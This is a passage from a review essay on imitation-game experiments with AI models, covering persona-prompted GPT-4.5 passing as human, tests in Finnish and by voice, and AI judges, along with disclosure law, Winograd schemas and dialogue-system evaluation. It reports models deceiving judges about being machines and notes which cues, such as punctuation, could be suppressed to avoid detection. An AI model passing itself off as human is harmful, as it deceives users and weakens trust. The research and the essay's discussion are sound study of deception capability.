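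Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing the partner's writing style, such as a typing error or a more human choice of words (27 percent of reasons), and how smoothly the conversation went (23 percent). Some could give no reason beyond a feeling. Verdicts were most accurate when judges cited how directly a partner dealt with questions or a partner's lack of knowledge. One judge chose a partner who "didn't know something that any AI should know", which extends Turing's point about deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to knowledge of every kind.

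Some judges had reasons for voting for ELIZA: it was sarcastic, or they didn't think an AI would be so rude. By 2025 people expected a machine to be helpful and polite, and ELIZA is neither. Judges chose it over a real person slightly more often than they did GPT-4o, though the difference is well within chance.

### More human than the humans

GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games, whereas a perfect copy of a person would win half. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a partner fits the judge's idea of a human and how poorly it fits her idea of an AI, rather than how closely a machine resembles a person. A machine can fit the judge's idea of a human better than a real person does, particularly if that person is formal, terse or well informed.

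Jones and Bergen reject the idea that a machine which wins too often has failed. They argue that if two people competed to seem the more human, judges would also choose some people more often than others. A machine that does better than most people at this is like one that writes better poems than most people. That is a fair reply if the question is whether the machine can pass for a person, because somebody who suspects nothing will accept it. But it doesn't make the machine "indistinguishable" from people, the word they use elsewhere in the paper.

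Their reading explains the pattern of results better than the idea that the judges were looking for intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with either prompt, yet it won twice as many games with the persona prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making human-like mistakes, which he thinks are not the traits Turing had in mind. The reading also implies the results will not last, since people's ideas about machines change as they use them.

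#### Did the prompt do the work?

One objection is that the researchers passed the test and the model merely followed their directions. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions from somebody, and that ELIZA consists of little besides instructions. A language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would say it was an AI. Developers could also train the character into the model so that it behaved the same way without a prompt, and nobody would think that changed what the result meant.

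This seems right about who deserves the credit. A person wrote a short description of the character, but the model produced every reply, to questions nobody had foreseen. The model's skill evidently mattered, since GPT-4.5 did considerably better than LLaMa with the same character.

Jones and Bergen also argue that tricks of style could not be enough, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than the actual person beside it. This is less convincing, because a judge who decides by slang and spelling would choose a machine that uses more slang over a 39-year-old who punctuates carefully. Jones and Bergen themselves say that the human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Testing this would be cheap and useful.

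The persona prompt makes it easier to seem human partly by lowering what a judge expects, as PARRY's paranoia did. The 2024 prompt told the model that it was not very knowledgeable and "pretty bad at math", which Temtsin and colleagues compare with the excuses built into Goostman. An introverted young person likewise has a reason to give short answers. A high win rate with such a persona is therefore weak evidence of how well the model could have answered.

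In response to the objection, Jones and Bergen concede that the model with the basic prompt failed to work out how to behave, even though it had been told it was in a Turing test. Bergen says the models can seem human but are perhaps less able to figure out what that would take.

### A model that wrote its own character

A Finnish experiment casts doubt on that summary, at least for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their planned test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. They then gave the prompt back to the model, adding only an instruction about answer length. The prompt's instructions were to pose as a Finn between 18 and 35, to avoid lists and "continual friendly validation", and to seem ordinary instead of intelligent or helpful. It also allowed the model to forget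 details and answer evasively.

The test was in Finnish, and Segersven and Henttonen predicted in their preregistration that the judges would identify the model. Language models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as members of the majority.

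Each participant judged one game while serving as the human comparator in someone else's. In each round, the judge typed a question, saw the two answers side by side and said which came from the person. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count either way.

That is close to guessing, but 33 firm verdicts are too few to rule out a moderate ability to spot the model. They are compatible with judges being right anywhere from about a third to two thirds of the time. The instruction about length may also have helped the model, because it gave the length of the human comparator's answer.

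In 23 cases, a judge cited colloquial language as a sign of a human author. Two of these judgments were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In one of the wrong judgments, the judge had asked what advice the partners would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer used a clipped spoken form, roughly equivalent to "gonna", and left out a comma. The other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first answer as the human one, but it came from the model.

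In older games between people, language was the best clue, since outsiders seldom master a group's way of talking. Here the judges did worse than chance when they relied on language. They did somewhat better when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings, or tried to exploit what they knew of language models' weaknesses. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that results depend on the judges' beliefs about AI as well as the model's abilities, which fits Jones and Bergen's reading. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

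### Speaking machines

All these tests used typed text, as Turing recommended. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that listen and answer aloud, and all nine failed. Volunteers recorded conversations with the systems, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long, and 397 other people listened to recordings and decided whether the second speaker was human. The listeners made 2,968 judgments, of which about 73 percent were correct. They judged the systems to be human in 7 to 31 percent of cases, depending on the system, and judged real people to be human in 87 percent of the English recordings and 70 percent of the Chinese ones.

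The systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people did. They were recognisable by their regular rhythm, stress on the wrong words, and lack of "um" and audible breathing. They also agreed, apologised and praised too much. When someone mentioned planning to spend five days in Korea, a typical reply would call it an absolutely amazing choice.

Listeners who knew AI well were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who knew it least. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for knowledgeable participants in typed tests. Perhaps people learn with practice to recognise features of a synthetic voice, while a persona prompt removes the corresponding features from text.

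The test was easier for the machines in one respect, because listeners could not ask questions. Li and colleagues also discarded recordings in which a system revealed what it was, and removed many human conversations with interruptions, which most systems could not yet imitate. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of what voice systems can do now.

### Imitating one particular man

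A judge who knows the person being imitated should be much harder to fool. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with a system that impersonated the paper's lead author. For each reply, the system searched an archive drawn from more than 400,000 messages from ten years of his conversations. It gave the most relevant passages to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with a personality profile, notes on his style and a short autobiography. The judges were friends who had known him for two to 13 years.

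Wellyanto and colleagues first played the game without a machine. In groups of three friends, one person tried to pass for another while the third judged, and the judges were right in only 17 of 30 rounds. In the main study, one friend judged while another friend and the system both posed as the author. The judges chose the system over the friend in seven of ten rounds, and over the author himself in seven of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and the researchers treat both as suggestive.

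The rules favoured impersonators. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask questions that only a friend could answer. The author also had to keep up two conversations at once, whereas the system used a separate copy for each. Nobody had told the judges that a machine was playing, though when the researchers asked afterwards, six of the 20 said they had suspected one.

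The judges who noticed something wrong mostly described exaggeration. The system used too many emojis, began several messages the same way, and typed "let's gooooo" early on, which the author usually saves for the end. It also failed to object when a friend called it incompetent. One judge recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party. The system saw the same exchange but did not react to it.

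### Judges and conditions still to try

Nobody has yet put a model with a good persona prompt before a panel of experts in AI or psychology in a controlled three-party test. Jones and Bergen asked participants to rate their own knowledge of language models and found that it made no consistent difference, but students who rate their knowledge highly are not experts. Temtsin and colleagues deliberately excluded computer scientists and philosophers as judges because Turing had wanted laymen.

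The judges also had little to gain by being right. Jones and Bergen gave course credit or a payment for taking part, and the Finnish participants entered a draw for gift cards. Wellyanto and colleagues paid for correct answers in the games between friends, but in the rounds with the machine everyone received the same amount. Judges offered a large sum for correct answers might quickly abandon small talk.

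Very long conversations also remain untried. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges had to answer questions as well as ask them, and typically asked only five. A judge who questioned one pair of partners for several hours could return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. Such a test would also be closer to a scam in which a swindler gains someone's trust over weeks.

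The judges in San Diego and online never learned whether they had been right. They took GPT-4.5 for the human in nearly three quarters of its games, so a judge who always chose the less convincing partner would have been right that often. With feedback after each round, judges might discover this strategy, and GPT-4.5 would then need a different persona to keep winning.

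## Whether seeming human goes with ability, and what it costs to reward it

Since a persona prompt alone doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, a win rate can't measure ability directly. It could still be a rough substitute if more capable machines generally seemed more human. Testing that requires scoring many machines on both ability and how human they seem, then comparing the scores.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues attempted this for language and vision in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026. Their preprint of September 2025 describes 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models. In the language tasks, people and machines captioned a picture, named a word they associated with another, or held a conversation. In the vision tasks, they named the main colour of a picture, named three things in it, or produced a sequence of eye movements across it. Then,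 in 72,191 tests, 1,916 people and ten AI judges decided whether an answer came from a person or a machine. Nearly all the judges saw a fixed answer or transcript and could not ask questions.

The imitation score, which Zhang and colleagues call detectability, is the average of how often judges recognise human answers as human and how often they recognise machine answers as a machine's. It is 1 when judges always tell the machine from people and 0.5 when they can't.

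| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

Human judges did only slightly better than chance in all six tasks. For eye movements, this is weak evidence about the machines, because people evidently can't read such patterns, whether a human or a machine produced them. When Zhang and colleagues laid identical eye movements over different pictures as a check, judges were right only half the time.

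### Good answers and human answers

A machine can make the same mistakes as people. If a dog is so well hidden in a picture that people and a machine both take it for a wolf, the machine has imitated people successfully even though it failed to recognise the dog. A machine can also describe a picture correctly but leave out what a person would find striking about it.

Zhang and colleagues report "minimal correlation" between how well models imitate people and how well they do on conventional performance measures. They compared the two directly only for image captions, which have two standard scores. BLEU counts how many of a caption's words and short phrases also occur in captions that people wrote for the same picture, and CIDEr gives extra weight to phrases that are rare elsewhere. A model called GIT had better caption scores than one called BLIP, but BLIP was the better imitator. Judges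 recognised only 37 percent of BLIP's captions as a machine's. In other pairs, the two models were equally easy to detect but had quite different caption scores.

This is thin evidence for a general claim. The comparison involved nine captioning models, so even a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.66. The models also differed little in detectability, which makes any correlation harder to see. BLEU and CIDEr are odd measures of ability, since both reward a caption for resembling what people wrote, so a correct caption in unusual words scores badly.

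Some other results suggest a connection between seeming human and ability. Detectron, the model that passed for human most often when naming objects, also scored very highly on the standard measure of object detection. GPT-4o, a general model with no special training for any of the six tasks, had a detectability between 0.44 and 0.56 in all of them. Below 0.5, judges are wrong more often than right. Many of the other agents were much older and built for a single task, so a weak relation among them may not hold among current models.

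The format of the test made a larger difference than the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues also built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 at the same time, and the judges were right every time. GPT-3.5's answers differed from people's in length and timing, and sometimes identified it as an AI program. When the researchers replaced it with a Llama model whose safeguards were disabled, 28 judges made mistakes, though fewer as the conversations got longer. In another variation, the human partners pretended to be machines, but the judges still recognised all of them, as Turing had expected.

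### The cues that give a machine away

Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that they can't tell whether their Finnish result reflects skilful mimicry or poor judging. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that can distinguish between the two.

The experiment used the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which the reader explains why a character lied, joked or misunderstood something. It included only answers that had received full marks, so judges couldn't identify a machine by its mistakes. Each of the 3,824 judges read one story and two answers, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Half had to pick the human answer and half the AI answer, and all explained their choice.

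Zhao and colleagues then measured 12 features of every answer, including length, typing errors, punctuation and redundancy. They used the differences between the two answers in each pair to fit two statistical models, one predicting which answer was the machine's and the other predicting which answer a judge would choose. If judges use the right cues in the right direction, the two models give each feature similar weights.

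The 12 features were enough to identify the author in 98 percent of the pairs with GPT-4 and about 93 percent of those with GPT-5. Human judges did far worse. Converted to percentages, the sensitivity scores that Zhao and colleagues report mean that people picked out GPT-4's answer about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5's about 65 percent. When they had to pick the human answer, they were right about 71 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 55 percent against GPT-5.

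GPT-4's answers could be recognised mainly because they were longer than people's, with more redundancy and fewer typing errors. Judges correctly treated length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were no longer noticeably longer, and the best clues were now dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors, but many judges still relied on length. On an index where 1 means that a judge weighs the cues exactly as the evidence warrants, judges scored between 0.70 and 0.78 against GPT-4. Against GPT-5 they scored 0.62 when looking for the AI answer and 0.35 when looking for the human one. Frequent chatbot users had adjusted better, but only when looking for the AI answer.

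The same models also served as judges. GPT-5 was right roughly 85 to 90 percent of the time and weighed the cues almost perfectly, at 0.92. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whichever question it was asked, so it was often right when asked for the AI answer and usually wrong when asked for the human one.

Human judges' stated reasons matched their choices moderately well. GPT-5, also acting as a judge, usually named features it had used, but it got the direction of some of them wrong. For example, it described detail and readability as signs of a machine when it had treated them as signs of a person in its choices. Experimenters who rely on judges' reasons, as Jones and Bergen did, should therefore check them against the verdicts.

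This experiment is more informative about ability than the caption scores, because the people and the models had all answered correctly and their answers were still easy to tell apart. But the models had no instructions to pass for human. A persona prompt that asked for typing errors and less punctuation would remove the best clues without improving the answers.

### Machines as judges

GPT-5's success suggests that machines could replace human judges in imitation tests. The evidence seems contradictory, since some automatic judges do much better than people and others detect almost no impostors.

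Training accounts for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues built simple classifiers for their tasks. For captions, a language model turned each caption into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples which patterns went with human authors. It recognised 72 percent of human captions and 83 percent of machine captions, far better than people did. Classifiers trained on only 40 examples, about as many as people had seen with feedback in a follow-up experiment, did worse than those people at captions but still better at word associations.

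The classifiers also used different cues than people did. In conversations, BlenderBot was the hardest program for people to recognise and the easiest for the classifier, which was given only single sentences. A classifier trained on some programs' conversations did slightly worse than people on programs that were new to it.

Language models can judge without such training. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave various models 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party games and asked which conversation in each pair had a human partner. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the two best language models and for the people who had played the games.

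| Judge | Machine had no persona prompt | Machine had a persona prompt | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96 | 59 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93 | 58 | 76 |
| Original human judges | 69 | 40 | 55 |

The persona prompt hurt the language models' judging about as much as it hurt people's, so the models' overall figure depends on what share of the machines they judged had one, which was about half in this collection. The judges were also newer than the models they were judging and may have seen such models' output during training, so these results don't show whether they could recognise models as new as themselves.

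GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, scored highest, at 89 percent. It relies on how predictable a text is to a language model, and the persona prompt made little difference to its results. But it recognised ELIZA only 59 percent of the time, while both language models in the table recognised ELIZA every time. If GPTZero were the judge in a contest, ELIZA would come close to passing and GPT-4.5 would fail badly, so it would be absurd to rank the two programs' abilities by the result.

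At the other extreme, *When machines judge humanness* describes seven chatbots, among them ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that put up to ten questions of their own to a hidden partner. In 238 tests, they recognised an AI partner as an AI only three times. Some of the partners were people, so the share of AIs they recognised is higher than 3 in 238. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports 98 tests in what appears to be the same study. That number would fit seven chatbots each questioning seven models under two sets of instructions, in which case they recognised about 3 percent of the AIs.

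These chatbots had one partner at a time and nearly always judged a machine to be human. The forced choice in the Inverse Turing Bench rules out this bias. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), AI examiners also overused the label "human", even though the AI participants wrote messages more than three times as long as people's. Several of the nine models that judged the recordings of Li and colleagues also called most conversations human, and the nine averaged 45 percent accuracy, against 73 percent for people.

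Bias can't be the whole explanation, because the seven chatbots gave AI partners an average 88 percent probability of being human, and real people only 78 percent. If they had been forced to choose which of two partners was human, they would probably have been wrong more often than right. The chatbots' age may matter. On the Inverse Turing Bench, GPT-3.5 was right only 40 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 60 percent, well below Opus 4.6.

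Questioning a partner is also a different task from reading a transcript. The models in the Inverse Turing Bench benefited from questions that people had thought of, but the seven chatbots had to think of their own. They often asked about emotions and memories, topics that suit a model trained on human writing. It is unclear how much asking the questions helps a judge. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who only read transcripts were less accurate than those who had asked the questions, but a replication by Rathi, Bergen and Jones found that the two groups performed similarly.

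### Counterfeit people and substitutes for workers

If an imitation score is weak evidence of ability, people who build machines to raise it may gain little, and some critics think those machines do harm. Hayes and Ford complained in 1995 that the test rewards con artistry. Daniel Dennett, who had defended Turing's test as evidence of thinking, went further in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 article in The Atlantic. He compared machines that pose as people to counterfeit money, which harms even people who never receive a false note because it weakens trust in real ones. He thought such machines would weaken trust between human beings, on which democracy depends, and he wanted severe penalties for making them and for passing them on.

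His comparison applies to deception, so a machine that sounds human but is clearly labelled isn't a counterfeit. But the people who run these systems have a motive to leave the label off. In *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind study, participants were less likely to agree with a justification for a choice if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson objected to making machines imitate people even when no one is deceived. In *The Turing Trap* (2022) he distinguished machines that substitute for workers from machines that let people do things they could not do before. He argued that workers lose bargaining power when machines can take over their tasks, and that wealth and influence pass to whoever controls the machines. He also thought that copying people was too modest a goal. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of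 the time, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would still have used clay pots and horse-drawn carts and had no modern medicine.

This is a stronger argument against matching human abilities than against passing imitation tests. A program can take over a translator's work without pretending to be a translator, and a model doesn't threaten anyone's job just by typing like an introverted 19-year-old. The two goals coincide mainly in work such as telephone sales, where customers may respond better if they think they are talking to a person. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge University research centre, summarises an article in Science that rejects both goals and argues against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human being.

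### The duty to disclose

Legislators have mostly restricted the deception rather than human-like conversation itself. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026. A narrower Californian law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

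Imitation tests bear on the European exception. If ordinary judges who know that one partner is a machine still pick the machine as the human most of the time, a customer who hasn't been warned can hardly find it obvious that they are talking to one. Disclosure has limits, though, as Weizenbaum's secretary showed.

The same reasoning is the best reply to people who want to abandon imitation tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* accepts that the test has limitations as a measure of intelligence but defends it as a measure of deception. Somebody has to find out how well machines can pass for people, because swindlers will use them whether or not researchers have tested them. Some of the test's faults become advantages for this purpose. Block's complaint about gullible judges no longer counts against the test, because fraud depends on gullible people, and a persona prompt makes the test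 more realistic, because a swindler would write one too.

A developer can measure a model's capacity to deceive without rewarding it, and could treat a high win rate as a hazard to report. But publishing the details can help others make models seem human. Anyone who reads that judges can identify GPT-5 by its punctuation can tell it to use less punctuation. Hager and colleagues analysed their judges' errors in more detail and decided not to publish a full list of the cues that others could exploit.

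## Replacing imitation with fixed questions and limited tasks

An imitation test can show how well a machine deceives people, but measuring its other abilities requires a different test. Several researchers have designed such tests by changing just one part of Turing's arrangement, such as the questions, the scoring or the questioner.

### Questions that allow no evasion

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern replaced conversation with a list of questions that each have two possible answers. The evasions of the Loebner programs suggested to them that free conversation was too easy to exploit and too hard to mark. They also disliked the deception that the imitation game requires, since a machine asked how tall it is has to invent a height or dodge the question.

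Each question comes from a Winograd schema, a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. The schema is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. The best-known schema concerns a trophy that doesn't fit in a brown suitcase "because it's too big". Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Only that word changes, so a reader must know that an object fails to fit either because it is too large or because its container is too small.

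The second sentence defeats many shortcuts. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun, for example, will choose the suitcase both times, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". Any other rule that ignores the changed word will also get one sentence right and the other wrong. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so such a program will be right about half the time, the same as if it had guessed. People should be right almost every time. A person needs about 25 minutes to answer 50 questions, and a computer can mark the answers.

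A program can sometimes use the changed word to choose the right answer without understanding the sentence. If women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or carcinogenic, the program can ignore the rest of the sentence, since pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. The question is also too easy if a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Levesque and colleagues replaced the car with a delivery truck. Other pairs are too ambiguous. If Frank is jealous when Bill says that "he" was the winner, Bill must have won, but if Frank is pleased, either man could be the winner.

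These restrictions made good schemas hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, finishing about three schemas in an hour of work each day. The standard set contains 285 sentences, but many researchers use only the first 273.

### How programs solved the schemas

In Winograd's example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it, and the verb determines which group "they" refers to. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics about words could settle such a case. For several years, results supported this view. Six programs entered the only contest, held in 2016, and the best scored 58 percent on the 60 pronoun questions in the qualifying round. According to the contest's web page,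 *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize and the second round did not take place.

Language models then improved quickly. In May 2019 a model trained by Kocijan and others got 72.5 percent of the 273 sentences right, and in November another group's model got 90.1 percent. That group had paid people online to write about 44,000 similar problems and trained its model on them.

Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the challenge's three original proponents, concluded that programs had beaten the test without acquiring the common sense it was meant to detect. They cite other researchers who attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, shortcuts left in the questions, and answers or reasoning leaked from the models' enormous training texts. When those researchers corrected for such problems, the scores fell considerably.

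None of these explanations accounts for much of the high scores by itself, however. Word association is enough to solve only 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, people often talk about repairing a roof but not about repairing a fallen tree. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score 57 percent. The model that scored 90.1 percent must have been right on at least 209 of the other 236 sentences, or 89 percent. Leaked answers can't explain everything either, because in June 2019 a model scored 89 percent on a version whose test questions came from an unpublished collection. Stricter scoring could require a program to get both sentences of a pair right, but a program that is right on 90 percent of single sentences would still solve at least 80 percent of the pairs.

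The models had evidently become good at working out what pronouns refer to, at least in sentences like these. It was a mistake to assume that a machine would need general common sense for this because people seem to use it. A model trained on such problems might choose the suitcase correctly and still be unable to use the same fact about containers to follow a story or plan how to load a van.

Kocijan and colleagues judged machines' common sense to be poor based on models from 2022 and earlier, so their judgment is weak evidence about current models. Their criticism of fixed question sets doesn't depend on that judgment. Once a set of questions is well known, people can train programs on thousands of similar ones, and a few hundred sentences cover very little of what people know. The collection has almost nothing about what one person thinks another believes, and very little about crafts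 such as knitting.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this outcome in a 2011 email to Davis. He expected engineers to find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence without working on the problem of understanding. That same year, the researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the program that scored 72.5 percent.

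The two-choice format made the schemas easy to mark, but it let a program succeed without giving a reason. In 2013 the researcher Charles Ortiz suggested that programs should also have to explain their answers. This might have kept the test useful for longer, since models that choose the right answer often fail to pick the right explanation. The organisers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark explanations. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) raises the same difficulty, and adds that letting programs explain themselves in their own words would probably introduce more ambiguity.

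### The case for keeping the conversation

A Winograd schema must have one obvious answer, but many sentences in ordinary speech don't. Neufeld and Finnestad (2020), in *In defense of the Turing test*, give the example of a man who cuts an opening in a wall for a new window, "but it was too big". Either the opening or the window could be too big. A schema writer would have to discard the sentence, whereas a listener would ask which was meant. They think open conversation tests this ability to resolve ambiguity. Two speakers clear up ambiguities together until each is confident enough about the other's meaning to continue, a state Neufeld and Finnestad call a "practical working understanding".

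They illustrate this with an exchange of emails. Susan writes to Mike that Peter, a former neighbour, has died. Mike is on holiday, so his assistant Eleanor replies and has to decide whether to disturb him. Susan says that Peter and Anne lived across from Mike until two years ago, but she doesn't know how close they were to him. Eleanor answers that if they lived across the street, Mike would be close to them.

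Eleanor may mean that neighbours are usually friends. If she is a digital assistant, she may have confused being friends with living nearby. If Susan just wants someone to pass the news on, the confusion is harmless. But if Susan knows that Mike badly needs a rest, she should check what Eleanor means before letting her forward the message. A fixed list of questions can't easily test this, because the right reply depends on what Susan wants and on what the two have already written.

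This is a good argument for conversation, but it doesn't require the machine to pass for a human being. Susan would have the same reason to ask for clarification if she knew that Eleanor was a program. Neufeld and Finnestad themselves imagine a version of the game in which the machine doesn't have to hide what it is, and mention a Google system that phones hairdressers to make appointments.

They also argue that Turing expected an active and critical judge, and that he allowed a machine to hide that it was a machine but not that it lacked intelligence. That is a fair reading of his viva voce passage. However, an organiser still has to find such judges, and in Jones and Bergen's experiments most judges made small talk, which seldom requires anyone to resolve a misunderstanding.

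### Scores that help the builder

In 2005 the computer scientist Paul Cohen objected that the Turing test doesn't show why a program failed. He compared failing it to receiving a rejection letter after a job interview, when the candidate can't tell whether the problem was his qualifications, something he said or his shirt. Cohen wanted tests that identify specific failings, that programs can already attempt, and that get harder as programs improve.

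His model was robot soccer. Its organisers aim to beat the human world champions within fifty years, but the first tabletop games took place on an ordinary ping-pong table, and teams without robots could compete in a simulation. Everyone can see who won each game, and a committee makes the rules a little harder every year.

Cohen proposed a similar progression for language. In his "Handy Andy" challenge, named after a student who sold term papers for up to $25 a page, a program must produce a five-page report on any subject. Early entries might paste together passages from web pages, later ones would organise the material, and eventually they would include original writing. Cohen chose five pages to give a program enough room to make revealing mistakes. He preferred a poor report on any subject to an excellent one on a few selected subjects, which is roughly the opposite of the approach behind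 Winograd schemas. He thought that a program with a broad but weak ability could improve, while one that excelled in a narrow area would probably stay narrow.

Cohen also used as an example a list of skills that schools expect of eight- and nine-year-olds, such as explaining why plants need light or arguing that recess should be longer. His daughter had written to Disney for a school assignment, complaining that knights always kill the dragons in its films. He admitted that marking such a letter is subjective, but a teacher can check separately whether it states a position and gives reasons for it, and can award extra points for tact. A child who loses marks for weak reasons then knows to work on them.

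Levesque and colleagues objected that the five-page report has no definitive guidelines for success and would depend on human judgement. This objection matters more now that language models can write five pages on almost any subject in a few minutes. Completing the task no longer distinguishes one model from another, so the result depends on how somebody marks the reports.

### Success as a satisfied user

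A system is easier to judge when it has only one job. By the 1990s, experimental telephone systems could give callers train times, and evaluators could check whether a caller had received the right one. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed a way to combine such results with a measure of the caller's effort. Their scheme judges a system by whether it satisfies its user, not by whether it seems human.

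One study compared two timetable systems. When a caller asks to go from Torino to Milano, System A mishears and asks the caller to confirm a trip from Trento to Milano before going on. System B doesn't check separately. It asks what time the caller wants to leave Merano for Milano, so the caller has to interrupt to correct it. System A gets more details right, but its calls take about twice as long, so someone has to decide whether accuracy or speed matters more.

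The calculation begins with task success. Each call should establish four facts: the city of departure, the city of arrival, the part of the day and the time of the train. The evaluator compares these with the facts the call was supposed to establish, then corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of facts that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. In an invented example, A gets 79.5 percent right and B gets 59 percent, with 7.9 percent expected by chance, so κ is 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B. A κ of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than chance.

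The second step subtracts the costs of the conversation:

Performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are measures that should be low, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing a misunderstanding. N converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, so that they are all on the same scale. Users rate their satisfaction after their calls, and linear regression finds the weights α, w₁ and w₂ that best predict these ratings. Once the weights are known, an evaluator can predict satisfaction without asking users.

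The table shows the averages for another invented set of data, with eight users for each system.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (the ratings run from 1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Task success (κ) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances per call | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances per call | 27.0 | 10.1 |

The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The total number of utterances drops out, because the long calls were mostly the ones with many repairs and it adds little new information. A is 0.24 standard deviations above average in task success and 0.69 above average in repairs, so its performance is

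0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44.

B's is +0.44, though with so few users the difference is not quite statistically significant. The method puts B ahead because its successful calls were so much less annoying. But four of B's eight users ended up with at least one wrong fact, compared with two of A's, so a railway might reasonably prefer A.

Cohen and Lane (2016), in *An Oral Exam for Measuring a Dialog System's Capabilities*, object that satisfaction is the wrong goal for many systems. A tutoring system should raise its pupils' test scores even if they dislike using it, and the designer of a debating system may want it to frustrate its opponents. They are right about the goal, but one could keep most of the method by using the regression to predict a pupil's progress instead of a rating. Their other objection is harder to answer. Task success depends heavily on experimental conditions,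 including which tasks people attempt and how much the system prompts them, so a high score may reflect easy requests.

Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights from one system to another, and noted that κ gives no extra credit for recommending an express over a slow local train. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), researchers applied the method to three real systems, for email, voice dialling and train schedules. It predicted users' ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that people now use it much less, mostly as a baseline for newer methods, because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

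### Judging a chatbot by its use

Most chatbots in the Loebner contests had no task that could be scored. In *Different measurements metrics to evaluate a chatbot system*, Abu Shawar and Atwell (2007) suggested giving chatbots such a task and having potential users evaluate them instead of contest judges. They adapted Richard Wallace's chatbot ALICE for three purposes and chose different measures for each.

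One version learned to converse in Afrikaans from recorded speech. In four sample conversations totalling 112 turns, it failed to find a matching reply only five times. But when an Afrikaans-speaking teacher sorted the replies into reasonable, strange but understandable, and nonsensical, the nonsensical ones were the most common. The low number of failures showed only that the program could keep talking, which a program can also do by evading questions. Users did find this version less repetitive than an earlier one that mostly answered "ja".

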